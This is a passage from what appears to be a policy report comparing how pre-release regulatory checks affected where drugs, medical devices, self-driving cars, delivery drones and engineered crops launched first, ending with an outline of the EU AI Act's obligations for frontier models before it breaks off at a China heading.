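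Companies usually patent a drug before the FDA's review starts, so every month of review uses up protection from competitors. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, a 31-month review costs about $2.6 billion in protected sales. In 1984, Congress tried to compensate companies by letting them extend a patent by up to five years. Olson notes that reviews stayed long and companies still launched most drugs abroad first.

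This fits the calculation in the previous section, where a longer sales life made a company less likely to skip a country but no less likely to launch elsewhere first. The 1984 law didn't change the launch order, which suggests that governments can't stop companies from launching elsewhere first just by making up for the time a pre-release check takes.

Approval rules probably explain most of the American lag between 1962 and 1992, and review times explain most of the recent European lag in cancer drugs. They explain much less of the delay in small markets such as Canada, where a large part comes from price negotiations and companies not applying for approval. How much of the American recovery after 1992 came from the FDA's reforms is uncertain, because Olson's largest estimates are the hardest to attribute to a particular rule.

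### Who bears the risk of going first

A country that gets a drug late can learn from patients elsewhere. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, studied drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004 and the side effects reported to it in the first two years after each approval. The longer a drug had been on sale abroad before its American approval, the fewer side effects Americans reported. Rare side effects often appear only when many people use a drug, so the US had in effect learned about them from foreign patients before approving it.

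Drugs launched first in the US had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, though they should have been the most dangerous if that were the only factor. Olson found the same pattern among both novel and less novel drugs, so less innovative drugs with more predictable effects don't seem to explain the difference. She suggests that companies may have chosen their strongest applications for a first launch in the US. A safety check before release may therefore influence which products a country gets first, as well as when it gets them.

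Researchers disagree about how much the old lag protected Americans. Olson cites a 2005 comparison by Abraham and Davis, which found that the FDA had delayed or kept out risky drugs that reached the British market. Wardell and Lasagna accept that this sometimes happened, as with ibufenac, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in Britain because it damaged the liver. But they argue that such drugs did little harm compared with older medicines already in wide use, and that Britain caught the problems early because it monitored drugs better after launch. They conclude that Americans lost more from waiting than they gained.

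### Joint review and reliance

Regulators can also reduce lags by working together. The FDA and EMA offer companies joint scientific advice while a drug is in development, so that one set of trials is more likely to satisfy both. Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 for cancer drugs, lets companies apply to several countries' regulators at around the same time. The regulators share their analysis, but each makes its own decision.

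The cancer figures suggest that simultaneous applications would save little time for a typical drug in the US and Europe, where companies already applied a median of only 20 days apart. Most of the potential gain there is in the 208 extra days of review, which regulators would have to shorten by sharing work or changing their own procedures. Simultaneous applications could help more in countries where companies apply late or not at all.

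Under reliance, a regulator uses another agency's assessment instead of repeating it. This can make a small market much cheaper to enter, because the company doesn't have to go through a full separate review. But the drug usually launches there second, because the regulator has to wait for the first agency's assessment.

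## Did medical devices reach Europe first because its rules were lighter?

Europe was clearly more lenient than the US with medical devices, unlike with most medicines since the 1990s. Until May 2021, both the EU and the US checked devices before sale, but the US required much more evidence that high-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, helped patients. Companies usually launched these devices in Europe first, often by about three years, even though many of the companies were American. The EU then tightened its rules. If lighter rules had drawn first launches to Europe, the stricter ones should have sent some of them back to the US.

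### The two systems before 2021

Congress put the FDA in charge of medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, injured several thousand women. The maker of a high-risk device must get premarket approval by showing that the device is safe and effective, which generally takes a clinical trial. Most lower-risk devices that need FDA review go through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows, often without a trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

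The European system dated from 1993. A manufacturer chose a notified body, one of the mostly private companies that European governments had authorised to certify devices. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) explains that the notified body checked whether a high-risk device was safe and worked as described, but not whether it benefited patients. For example, it could certify a device for destroying tumours because the device destroyed tissue safely, while the FDA would also want to know whether patients did better. A certificate from one notified body let the manufacturer sell the device in every EU country.

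The American standard is sometimes less demanding than this suggests. *From Registry to Reality* (2025), a commentary on post-launch monitoring of devices, points out that even premarket approval has flexible data requirements, and that only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

### How much earlier devices reached Europe

One of the longest estimates comes from the Boston Consulting Group's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), which started from all 401 original premarket approvals that the FDA granted from 2000 to 2011 and found European dates for 172 of the devices. Those 172 reached the US an average of 43 months after Europe (median 35). BCG took its figure for European review times from a survey of companies in a Californian industry group, and the industry has an interest in making the FDA look slow.

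University researchers found a somewhat shorter lag. *Pre-Marketing Authorization of New Medical Devices in the European Union* (Abraham, Gholmie and colleagues, 2013) compared European and American approval dates for 201 devices. Europe was ahead by an average of 31 months and came first for 85% of the devices. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) studied heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices certified in Europe from 2005 to 2010. Of the 206 approved in both places, 63% came to Europe first. TCTMD's news report on that study, *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, gives the lag for each American approval route. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) found a much shorter lag for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open the heart's arteries.

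| Source | Devices | Europe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | High-risk, approved in the US 2000–2011 | 43 months (average), 35 (median) |
| Abraham and colleagues | New devices, 2000–2012 | 31 months (average), 29 (median) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Needed a new premarket approval in the US | 36 months (median) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Used the 510(k) route in the US | 1 month (median) |
| Grennan and Town | Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | 10 months (average) |

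The independent figures for high-risk devices are close to BCG's, so industry bias doesn't seem to have created the lag. But all of these studies used incomplete dates, because notified bodies often didn't announce when they certified a device. BCG had no date for 130 of the 302 devices it knew were on sale in Europe.

Studies that start from American approvals also miss devices that never reached the US. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices in Europe*, found that only seven of 27 newly certified European devices also had FDA approval.

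### Why the lag came from the rules

The two rows for Hwang and colleagues are the best evidence that the American rules caused Europe's lead. The lead was a month for devices that the US required only to be similar to an older device, and three years for those that needed evidence of effectiveness. Both groups of devices came from the same industry and entered the same two markets, so a general preference for launching in Europe would have affected both.

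The timing supports the same conclusion. Europe kept the same basic system throughout the 2000s, while the FDA's average approval time rose from 12.5 months in 2000 to 29.3 months in 2010, according to BCG. The average lag also rose, from 38 months for devices approved in 2000–2005 to 47 months for those approved in 2006–2011.

Orthopaedic devices were an exception to Europe's usual lead. OrthoBuzz (2016), an orthopaedics blog, notes that the FDA approved them faster than Europe did in the data from Hwang and colleagues.

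For high-risk devices, gathering the evidence seems to have taken longer than the FDA's review. BCG attributes 52% of the 42.8-month US lag behind Europe to the period before the FDA received an application, but the share is 60% by its own figures. The FDA took 20.4 months to review a device and European bodies took 3.4, so slower review accounts for 17 months of the lag and the other 25.8 came earlier. By contrast, companies submitted recent cancer drugs to both regulators at nearly the same time. If the FDA had matched Europe's review speed but kept its evidence requirements, Americans would still have waited about two years longer than Europeans for high-risk devices.

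Rising and Moscovitch found a similar pattern in 27 devices that the FDA had prioritized for review because they addressed a serious unmet need. The main trial took a median of three years and the review 15 months. Of the 20 devices that were new to American patients, 15 were already available abroad.

### Why the first device of a kind waits longer

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of each kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in FDA approval than the devices that followed it, which implies roughly 28 months for the first and 21 for a later one. She estimates that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that early entrants had an advantage with the regulator.

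Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. A more likely cause of delay is that nobody has yet settled what evidence a new kind of device needs. Stern suggests that timely guidance documents could clear up some of this uncertainty, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of her research. Similarly, some manufacturers told BCG that the FDA had asked for different data after they applied than it had in early meetings, or that new staff had to learn about the device from scratch.

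This gives the inventor of a new kind of device the strongest reason to start in Europe. It may also help explain the short lag for stents, since Grennan and Town studied only second-generation or later stents.

The extra wait also affects which companies go first. Smaller ones are less likely to be pioneers, according to the Smith School of Business. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA loosened its rules for certain types of device, companies produced more and better new technologies of those types, with the increase particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms. Strict checks before release therefore keep some products from ever appearing, as happened with medicines after 1962.

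### What stents reveal about the value of testing

Grennan and Town asked whether the extra American testing was worth the wait. They used monthly records of stent purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 hospitals in the US. Doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from in Europe and 11 in the US. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the US.

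Before a stent entered the US, it had typically been tested in trials with 1,313 patients that lasted 28 months in total. For stents entering Europe with published trials, the figures were 280 patients and 19 months. The nine extra months of trials nearly match the ten-month lag.

To treat the difference in rules as a natural experiment, Grennan and Town had to show that differences in demand for stents hadn't caused it. They argue that the cause was political. Congress was reacting to the Dalkon Shield, while European governments wanted a common market in devices without repeating their long and frustrating effort to harmonise rules for food and drugs. Heart disease was about as common in both places, and hospitals used stents at similar rates. Stent prices were lower in Europe, which should have encouraged companies to launch in the US first.

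Grennan and Town mainly compared stents sold in Europe that were also in American trials with stents sold there that were not. Both groups had the same doctors and the same European rules. If doctors learned from the American trials, their opinions of the stents in those trials should have settled sooner. Grennan and Town inferred these opinions from market shares, measured on a logarithmic scale. At launch, the standard deviation of the shares was similar in both groups, at 0.89 for stents in American trials and 0.99 for the others. Two years later, it was 0.39 for stents in American trials and 0.84 for the others. The stents in American trials also gained more users on average, as one would expect if doctors avoid products they are unsure about.

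The trials could also hurt a stent's sales. CoStar, which Johnson & Johnson had acquired, looked promising in small early studies, but its share of the European market collapsed when the full American trial showed it was less effective than existing stents.

As a check, Grennan and Town repeated the analysis for the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries. These balloons faced similar requirements in Europe and the US, and on average they reached both places at the same time. Their sales showed no sign that doctors were learning from trials.

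The raw comparison is weaker than it looks, however. The spread narrowed by 0.34 more for stents in American trials than for the others, but with a standard error of 0.25, which means that chance could plausibly explain the difference. The argument relies more on a statistical model that also accounts for prices, competing stents and differences between hospitals. In the model, a doctor's uncertainty about a new stent, *u*, depends on the number of months of American-style trials beyond the European requirement, *m*:

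*u* = 1 / √(1/0.31² + 18.8 + 1.61*m*)

The 0.31 is the uncertainty with no testing, the 18.8 is the information from European trials, and each month of American trials adds another 1.61. European testing alone reduces the uncertainty from 0.31 to 0.19. Twelve months of American trials then reduce it to 0.14, but another 12 months reduce it only to 0.12.

Ordinary use in Europe added nothing measurable to what was known about these stents. Doctors implanted them in large numbers, but nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome. European doctors got the stents first but learned about them mainly from the trials that the US required. Grennan and Town estimate that if the US had lowered its requirements to the European level, Europe's total benefit from stents would have fallen by 6.4%.

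They then estimated the best length for trials before launch. Each extra month delays access and costs the manufacturer an assumed $1.6 million, which may lead companies to drop some stents. The best requirement was 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, depending on whether companies dropped stents that would no longer be profitable. The American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

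Europe had less to gain from matching the American requirement, because it could learn from the American trials at no cost. Allowing for that, the best European requirement was only 6 or 13 months longer than the existing one and raised total benefit by between 1.0% and 2.7%. A lenient country can therefore do fairly well by relying on testing done for a strict one, as long as companies still want to enter the strict country's market.

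These results are hard to transfer to other products. If doctors had been half as uncertain about new stents, the best additional requirement would have been a month at most. The analysis also takes the invention of stents as given, so it leaves out the effect on innovation that Rogers found. Because both systems checked for basic safety, the analysis can't show whether a government could do without such checks.

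Better monitoring after launch would have the largest effect on how much testing is needed before it. Grennan and Town find that if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, extra trials before launch would be unnecessary and the total benefit from stents would rise by up to 18%.

### Were Europeans taking the risk?

Hwang and colleagues found that by January 2016, 27% of the devices approved first or only in Europe had been the subject of a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other differences, they estimated that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2.

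This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the problems. Companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe because they expected trouble with the FDA. In that case the recalls would partly reflect which products companies chose to launch there.

Recall rates are also a poor measure of how strict a regulator is. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that within the US, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route. This is because devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, not because the stricter review made them less safe. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the regulatory route, which partly addresses this problem but can't remove every difference in risk.

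BCG reached the opposite conclusion. Among its high-risk devices approved in the US from 2008 to 2011, it found only two with a recall or safety problem between their European and American approvals, and it rejected the idea that Europeans were "guinea pigs". But its sample included only devices that the FDA went on to approve, so it left out any that failed in Europe and never reached the US. European recalls were also hard to trace. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (2012), a systematic review, reports that researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices in British safety alerts for details such as the clinical data behind the approval, and only four supplied them. The review found just one direct comparison of European and American recalls. A consulting firm produced it without peer review, with funding from the American industry association AdvaMed.

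In 2012 the FDA published a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved and the US had not. Grennan and Town report that four of them caused significant harm and that the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. These cases confirm that the American rules kept out some bad products, but the FDA selected them, so they can't show how often that happened.

Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors "essentially" didn't use devices until they had seen trial results, often from the US. If so, a first launch in Europe would have exposed few patients. The stent records suggest he overstated this. In an average month, 49% of the stents that European hospitals used were not available in the US, including 23% that never became available there.

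### Did the order reverse after May 2021?

In 2017 the EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices and more data collection after launch. Grennan and Town, writing on a London School of Economics blog, called the increased clinical requirements a step in the right direction, at least for stents.

By the earlier figures, Europe would have lost nine months of its ten-month lead in stents if it had demanded the same trials as the US. For high-risk devices in general, BCG's figures imply that it would have lost about 26 months of its 43-month lead but kept the 17 months that came from faster review. Stricter evidence rules alone should therefore shrink Europe's lead but not necessarily reverse it. Most high-risk devices would reach the US first only if European certification also became much slower or companies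 delayed applying in Europe.

Manufacturers have said in trade-association surveys that they now give the EU lower priority for first approvals. This is some evidence that their plans have changed, but these companies want the EU to relax the rules, so they may overstate the change. Even a company that applies to the FDA first may launch in Europe first if the American review takes longer. The launch studies described above all predate the new rules, so they can't show whether the order of launches has changed.

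Repeating these comparisons for devices approved since 2021 would require reliable European dates. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) still found a lack of public data in the EU, and cites a notified body that refused to release clinical data it considered commercially sensitive. Several parts of Eudamed, the EU's device database, became compulsory in May 2026, which should make later comparisons easier.

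Companies had four years' notice of the new rules and could hurry devices through the old system before the new rules began to apply in May 2021. If they did, comparing launches just before and just after that date would exaggerate the change. Launches from before 2017 would make a better baseline.

Even a clear shift to the US could have been caused by a shortage of notified bodies to certify devices, rather than by stricter evidence requirements. The regulation made notified bodies qualify again, and by May 2021 far fewer had done so than the 74 that BCG counted under the old system. A company with all its evidence ready could still have had to wait for one to examine it. A shortage should have delayed every type of device that needs a certificate, with delays shortening as more notified bodies qualified, while stricter evidence requirements should mainly delay high-risk devices that need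 new trials, for as long as the requirements remain in place.

The EU first addressed the limited capacity to certify devices. In 2023 it gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get certificates under the new rules, without lowering the standard of evidence. This kept existing products on sale, but companies withdrawing products from Europe or launching new ones elsewhere first are separate problems.

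In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision. It would end the five-year limit on certificates, which would mainly reduce the time notified bodies spend on renewals. It would also create a faster route to market for breakthrough devices, which have the most reason to launch wherever approval comes soonest.

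## Did self-driving cars, drones and engineered crops start in permissive places?

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and engineered crops started in permissive places less consistently than medicines and medical devices, which usually launched first where approval was easier. Companies took early trials to places with lighter rules, but Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, now has most of its cars in California, which requires a series of permits. Another company launched an engineered maize seed first in a country that had fully approved it, and later paid $1.5 billion because a second country had not approved it.

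### Uber leaves San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, its home city, without a California testing permit. It argued that the rule didn't apply because a safety driver sat in every car, according to Fortune (2016). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016) reports that by the next day Uber had put its cars on trucks to Arizona, which required no special permit.

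California's rule pushed Uber's self-driving cars out of the state, but it didn't change where Uber first deployed them. *Uber sends SF self-driving cars to Arizona after backlash* (Fox 5 DC, 2016) notes that Uber had already run a similar pilot in Pittsburgh for three months. Uber may also have chosen Arizona for another reason. Fortune reported that the company already had efforts under way there, and a spokesman wouldn't say whether it had planned to test there anyway.

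The permit was also fairly easy to get. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, describes the requirements in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A company had to train its operators, test its cars in controlled conditions first, and report crashes and any time the automated system disengaged. It couldn't charge passengers. By January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 of these permits, so the requirement can't have made California unworkable for most developers.

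On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking and designed its own system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at her phone.

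The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona had never asked Uber for an application or a safety plan. The governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other company could still legally test in the state as Uber had.

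It's uncertain whether California's permit would have prevented the crash. The permit required operators to monitor the car actively, which the operator in Tempe failed to do, but the requirement couldn't guarantee that operators would comply. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer. The move did change who faced the risk, and the woman who died was a bystander who hadn't chosen to try the product.

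After the crash, Uber resumed testing in December 2018 in Pennsylvania rather than in another lenient state. Pennsylvania had written testing guidance partly in response to the crash. Its permits were voluntary, but Uber applied for one and put two operators in each car. All six developers testing in the state had permits, and officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the state's stamp of approval. A safety check can therefore attract some developers, particularly those that have just lost the public's trust.

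### Waymo and Tesla under the same permits

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is also based in California and also started elsewhere. Waymo (2020) dates the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads to 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas. The company began a programme for selected riders around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017 and opened its driverless service to the public there on 8 October 2020.

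On 10 August 2023, 34 months after the public launch in Phoenix, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco (CPUC, 2023). Robotaxi companies need a permit from the commission as well as one from the DMV. Passengers in San Francisco didn't have to wait that long for a driverless ride, because Waymo was already allowed to carry them for free before the decision.

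Arizona's rules were probably part of the reason Waymo chose Phoenix over California. Arizona's governor explicitly allowed driverless operation in 2015, while California's utilities commission didn't set its requirements for driverless passenger services until 2020. Phoenix's dry weather and wide, straight roads may also have influenced the choice, since San Francisco has fog and steep hills. But Los Angeles and San Diego are also sunny, so weather alone doesn't explain why Waymo went outside the state. Access to talent should have favoured the San Francisco area, where Waymo had its engineers, and demand should have favoured California's big cities.

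Waymo's later growth, by contrast, was concentrated in California. At the start of 2025 it had commercial services in three cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September 2026 it was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), it had at least 3,800 cars nationwide, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The two Californian cities therefore had about 55% of the fleet. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

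Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026) reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. A smaller market might not have justified that effort.

Tesla has made the opposite choice so far. It launched its robotaxis in Austin, which has far fewer regulatory barriers, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has often blamed California's rules for the lack of a driverless service there. But by February 2026 Tesla had not applied for anything beyond California's entry-level testing permit. It had recorded only 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told reporters that regulators were ready but Tesla was not.

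Tesla has its headquarters and a large factory in Austin, so it might have started its robotaxi service there under any rules. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the state's register on 10 November 2026, up from 42 in late May, while Waymo had 1,297. The register doesn't record how many carry passengers.

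The same Californian permit requirements delayed Waymo and have so far kept Tesla's driverless service out, seemingly because Waymo was willing to do more testing there. A strict state may therefore keep out mainly the companies that have done the least testing, which is part of the purpose of a safety check.

A place with few rules isn't always permissive. Waymo often progresses more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In 2019 Pennsylvania had no permit for driverless cars, and officials read the ordinary vehicle code as requiring a driver inside. Arizona attracted companies partly because it had clearly allowed driverless cars.

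### Drone deliveries in Rwanda and Britain

Two American companies made early drone deliveries abroad in 2016. Zipline, a Californian start-up, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December, near Cambridge, England.

American rules severely restricted both services. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's first general rule for small commercial drones, took effect in August 2016. It required the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which made it impractical to deliver to a hospital an hour's drive away. The agency could waive this requirement for some flights, but not for carrying other people's property for payment.

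Amazon's choice is the better evidence that permission decided where testing happened. It had a huge customer base at home, and people near Cambridge had no special need for fast parcels. In March 2015 an Amazon executive told Congress that American officials had taken so long to approve a test drone that it was already obsolete, and that other countries had let the company start testing within a month or two. Amazon wanted looser rules, so it had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. But in July 2016 the British aviation authority agreed to let it test flights beyond the operator's sight and with one person operating several drones, both of which Part 107 restricted.

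Amazon also had engineers in Cambridge, which may explain why it chose Britain over other willing countries. The British trial never became a national service. Amazon's regular drone deliveries to American customers started in California and Texas in late 2022, after the Federal Aviation Administration certified it as an air carrier.

Local need mattered much more in Rwanda. The country is hilly, many of its roads are slow, and blood spoils too quickly for a small hospital to stock every type. Most American hospitals can get blood by road, so drone delivery would have been less useful to them even if the rules had allowed it.

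Many countries have bad roads and short supplies of blood, but Zipline started its drone deliveries in only one of them, Rwanda. Need probably narrowed the choice to a few dozen countries. Zipline then chose Rwanda because its government wanted the project and could be both regulator and customer, since it controlled the airspace and ran the health system that would pay for the flights.

Zipline's later start in the US doesn't separate the effect of demand from the effect of regulation. It began flying medical supplies for a hospital group in North Carolina in May 2020, when the pandemic had made contact-free delivery more useful and also led American officials to grant a waiver.

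### Europe's halt on engineered crops

Engineered crops contain genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. The EU approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered a halt. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing the crops. The US, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel concluded in 2006 that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice.

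The halt came too late to affect where farmers first grew these crops on a large scale, because Americans had started in 1996. It mainly stopped Europeans from following. The area planted worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. Within the EU, only Spain grew a significant amount, and its crop was insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the halt.

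The shift is clearer in research. The halt applied to sales, not experiments, but companies and institutes proposed about three quarters fewer field trials in the EU in 2001 than in 1998. Companies have little reason to test a crop where they can't sell it. Some of this work must have been dropped rather than moved, since a trial in Iowa reveals little about how a plant copes with French soil and pests. Some of it did leave, but more slowly. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, nearly eight years after approvals resumed.

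Public hostility makes it hard to say how much of this the halt caused. During the halt, European supermarkets were removing engineered ingredients from their products and activists were destroying trial plots. Voters' objections also led the governments to stop approvals, so the political and commercial obstacles shared a cause. European planting stayed very small after the formal halt ended in 2004, which suggests that the halt was only one obstacle, although the EU continued to approve hardly any crops for cultivation.

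American farmers were affected too, losing most of their maize sales to the EU because shippers couldn't guarantee that a cargo was free of varieties that Europe hadn't approved. They kept planting those varieties anyway. When the same problem arose with China, American courts had to decide who should pay for it.

### The maize that China had not approved

Syngenta, a Swiss seed company, spent more than $100 million and 15 years developing Agrisure Viptera, a maize with an insect-resistance trait called MIR162. American regulators cleared it in 2010, and Syngenta sold it to American farmers for the 2011 season. MPR News' *Syngenta settles U.S. farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* (2017) reports that China, which was buying a growing amount of American maize, did not approve imports of Viptera until December 2014.

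China's rule was a host-country gate, so it applied only to what entered China. In principle, Syngenta could sell the seed at home while exporters sent other maize to China.

In practice, exporters couldn't tell Viptera from other maize. Grain elevators and shippers mix maize from many farms, so a small amount of Viptera could make a whole cargo unacceptable. China began rejecting shipments in late 2013. It turned away millions of tons, according to the Associated Press' *Syngenta settles US farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* (2017), and most of the farmers who later sued had never grown Viptera.

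The size of the loss is disputed. A grain trade association estimated in early 2014 that the industry had lost between $1 billion and $2.9 billion. AgWeb's *Farmers Sue Syngenta Over Viptera* reports the farmers' claim that China's rejection of 131 million bushels, or about 3.3 million tonnes, had cost them as much as $3 billion by lowering prices. Their experts later told a Kansas court that the damage was about $5 billion. Syngenta blamed wider market forces for the fall in prices and said China had not been a big importer when the company launched the seed. It also objected to making farmers' choices depend on a Chinese veto.

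The Kansas jury awarded nearly $218 million to about 7,300 growers in June 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Syngenta agreed to settle that September. In March 2018 it announced a total of $1.51 billion for growers, grain handlers and ethanol plants, according to University of Maryland's *Syngenta Announces $1.51 Billion Dollar Settlement to MIR162 Class Action Suit*. Syngenta admitted no fault, so the settlement doesn't establish how much of the price fall China's decision caused.

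The compensation was small for individual farmers. *Q&A*, a University of Nebraska guide by Aiken, estimated it at 5 to 7 cents a bushel after legal fees. The total payout was up to 15 times the development cost Syngenta had cited and, according to Reuters' *ADM, Cargill still pursue Syngenta over China GMO corn rejections* (2017), more than half a year's profit for the company. The grain traders Cargill and ADM were still suing separately.

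In the earlier calculation, a developer gains by launching elsewhere first only if keeping the markets apart costs less than the revenue it earns during the wait. For maize, keeping them apart would have required separate storage and transport from the farm to the port. Syngenta didn't pay for that, and other people bore the cost of the mixing for several years, until the verdict and the settlement shifted much of it back to the company.

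That liability gives a seed company a good reason to wait. Monsanto got American clearance for its Xtend soybeans in January 2015, a few months after thousands of farmers had begun suing Syngenta. It delayed the commercial launch until February 2016, when China approved imports. American farmers got the seed a season late because of China's import rule, even though nobody was going to plant it there. This is the reverse of displacement, since the importing country's rule delayed the first launch in the more permissive country.

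### Presence, leakage and movement

The products differ in whether they must be physically present to be useful, how easily they cross borders once on sale, and how easily a company can move the work.

| Product | Physically present? | Crosses borders after launch? | Easy to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Yes, on local roads | Hardly at all | Test cars, yes; a citywide service, no |
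| Delivery drones | Yes, in local airspace | Hardly at all | Trials, yes; a delivery network, no |
| Engineered crops | Seed, yes; the harvest travels | Yes, in mixed grain | Research, partly; farmland, no |

A local rule is easy to enforce when the product has to be physically present. California could stop Uber's pilot by cancelling 16 vehicle registrations, without Uber's cooperation or any power over what the company did in Arizona. A robotaxi in Phoenix also can't injure anyone in San Francisco, so a state with strict rules is protected from the risks of a launch in a neighbouring state.

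Trials went to permissive places more readily than large services did because trials are easier to move. Uber took its self-driving cars out of San Francisco in a day with a few trucks. A robotaxi business needs depots, detailed maps and, above all, passengers, and it can't serve San Franciscans from Arizona. Waymo and Amazon both tried their products on the public elsewhere, then built larger services in places that had delayed them. A company that could serve customers in a strict place from somewhere else would have less reason to return and comply.

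Leakage gives a strict country influence over launches abroad only if someone suffers a loss as a result. China could turn ships away, American farmers depended on the sales, and an American court made the seed company liable. Downloadable AI models cross borders even more easily than mixed grain, but a government that objects to one has no cargo to reject. Unless that government could penalize the developer in some other way, the model would enter the country anyway and the government would have no say over the launch.

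## What must a developer do before release under current AI laws?

Most AI laws now in force let a developer release a frontier model without permission. The European Union and California require safety information by the time of release, and New York will from January 2027. South Korea requires risk assessments but not approval. China is the main exception, because a company there must in practice complete a government filing before opening a generative AI service to the public. The United States has no federal law of this kind, although several bills in Congress would let officials test a model before release or stop its use.

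### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

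A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power before training starts, so the notification can be due long before the model is ready. Notifying the Commission doesn't start a review period during which the developer has to wait.

The developer must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no minimum result for the evaluation, so the developer decides whether the results are good enough for release.

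Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs it must write a safety report on each new model, covering the risks it tested for, the results and its reasons for releasing it. The report is due to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. If the developer is acting in good faith and supplies a shorter interim report, the AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days later, so the public can have the model three weeks before the regulator has the full version. Developers that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance in some other way.

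These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

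The EU requires no prior approval for a general-purpose model. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models "before release", which could suggest that approval is required. The Act allows an evaluation when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It doesn't require every model to be evaluated or the developer to hold a model back during an evaluation.

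### China

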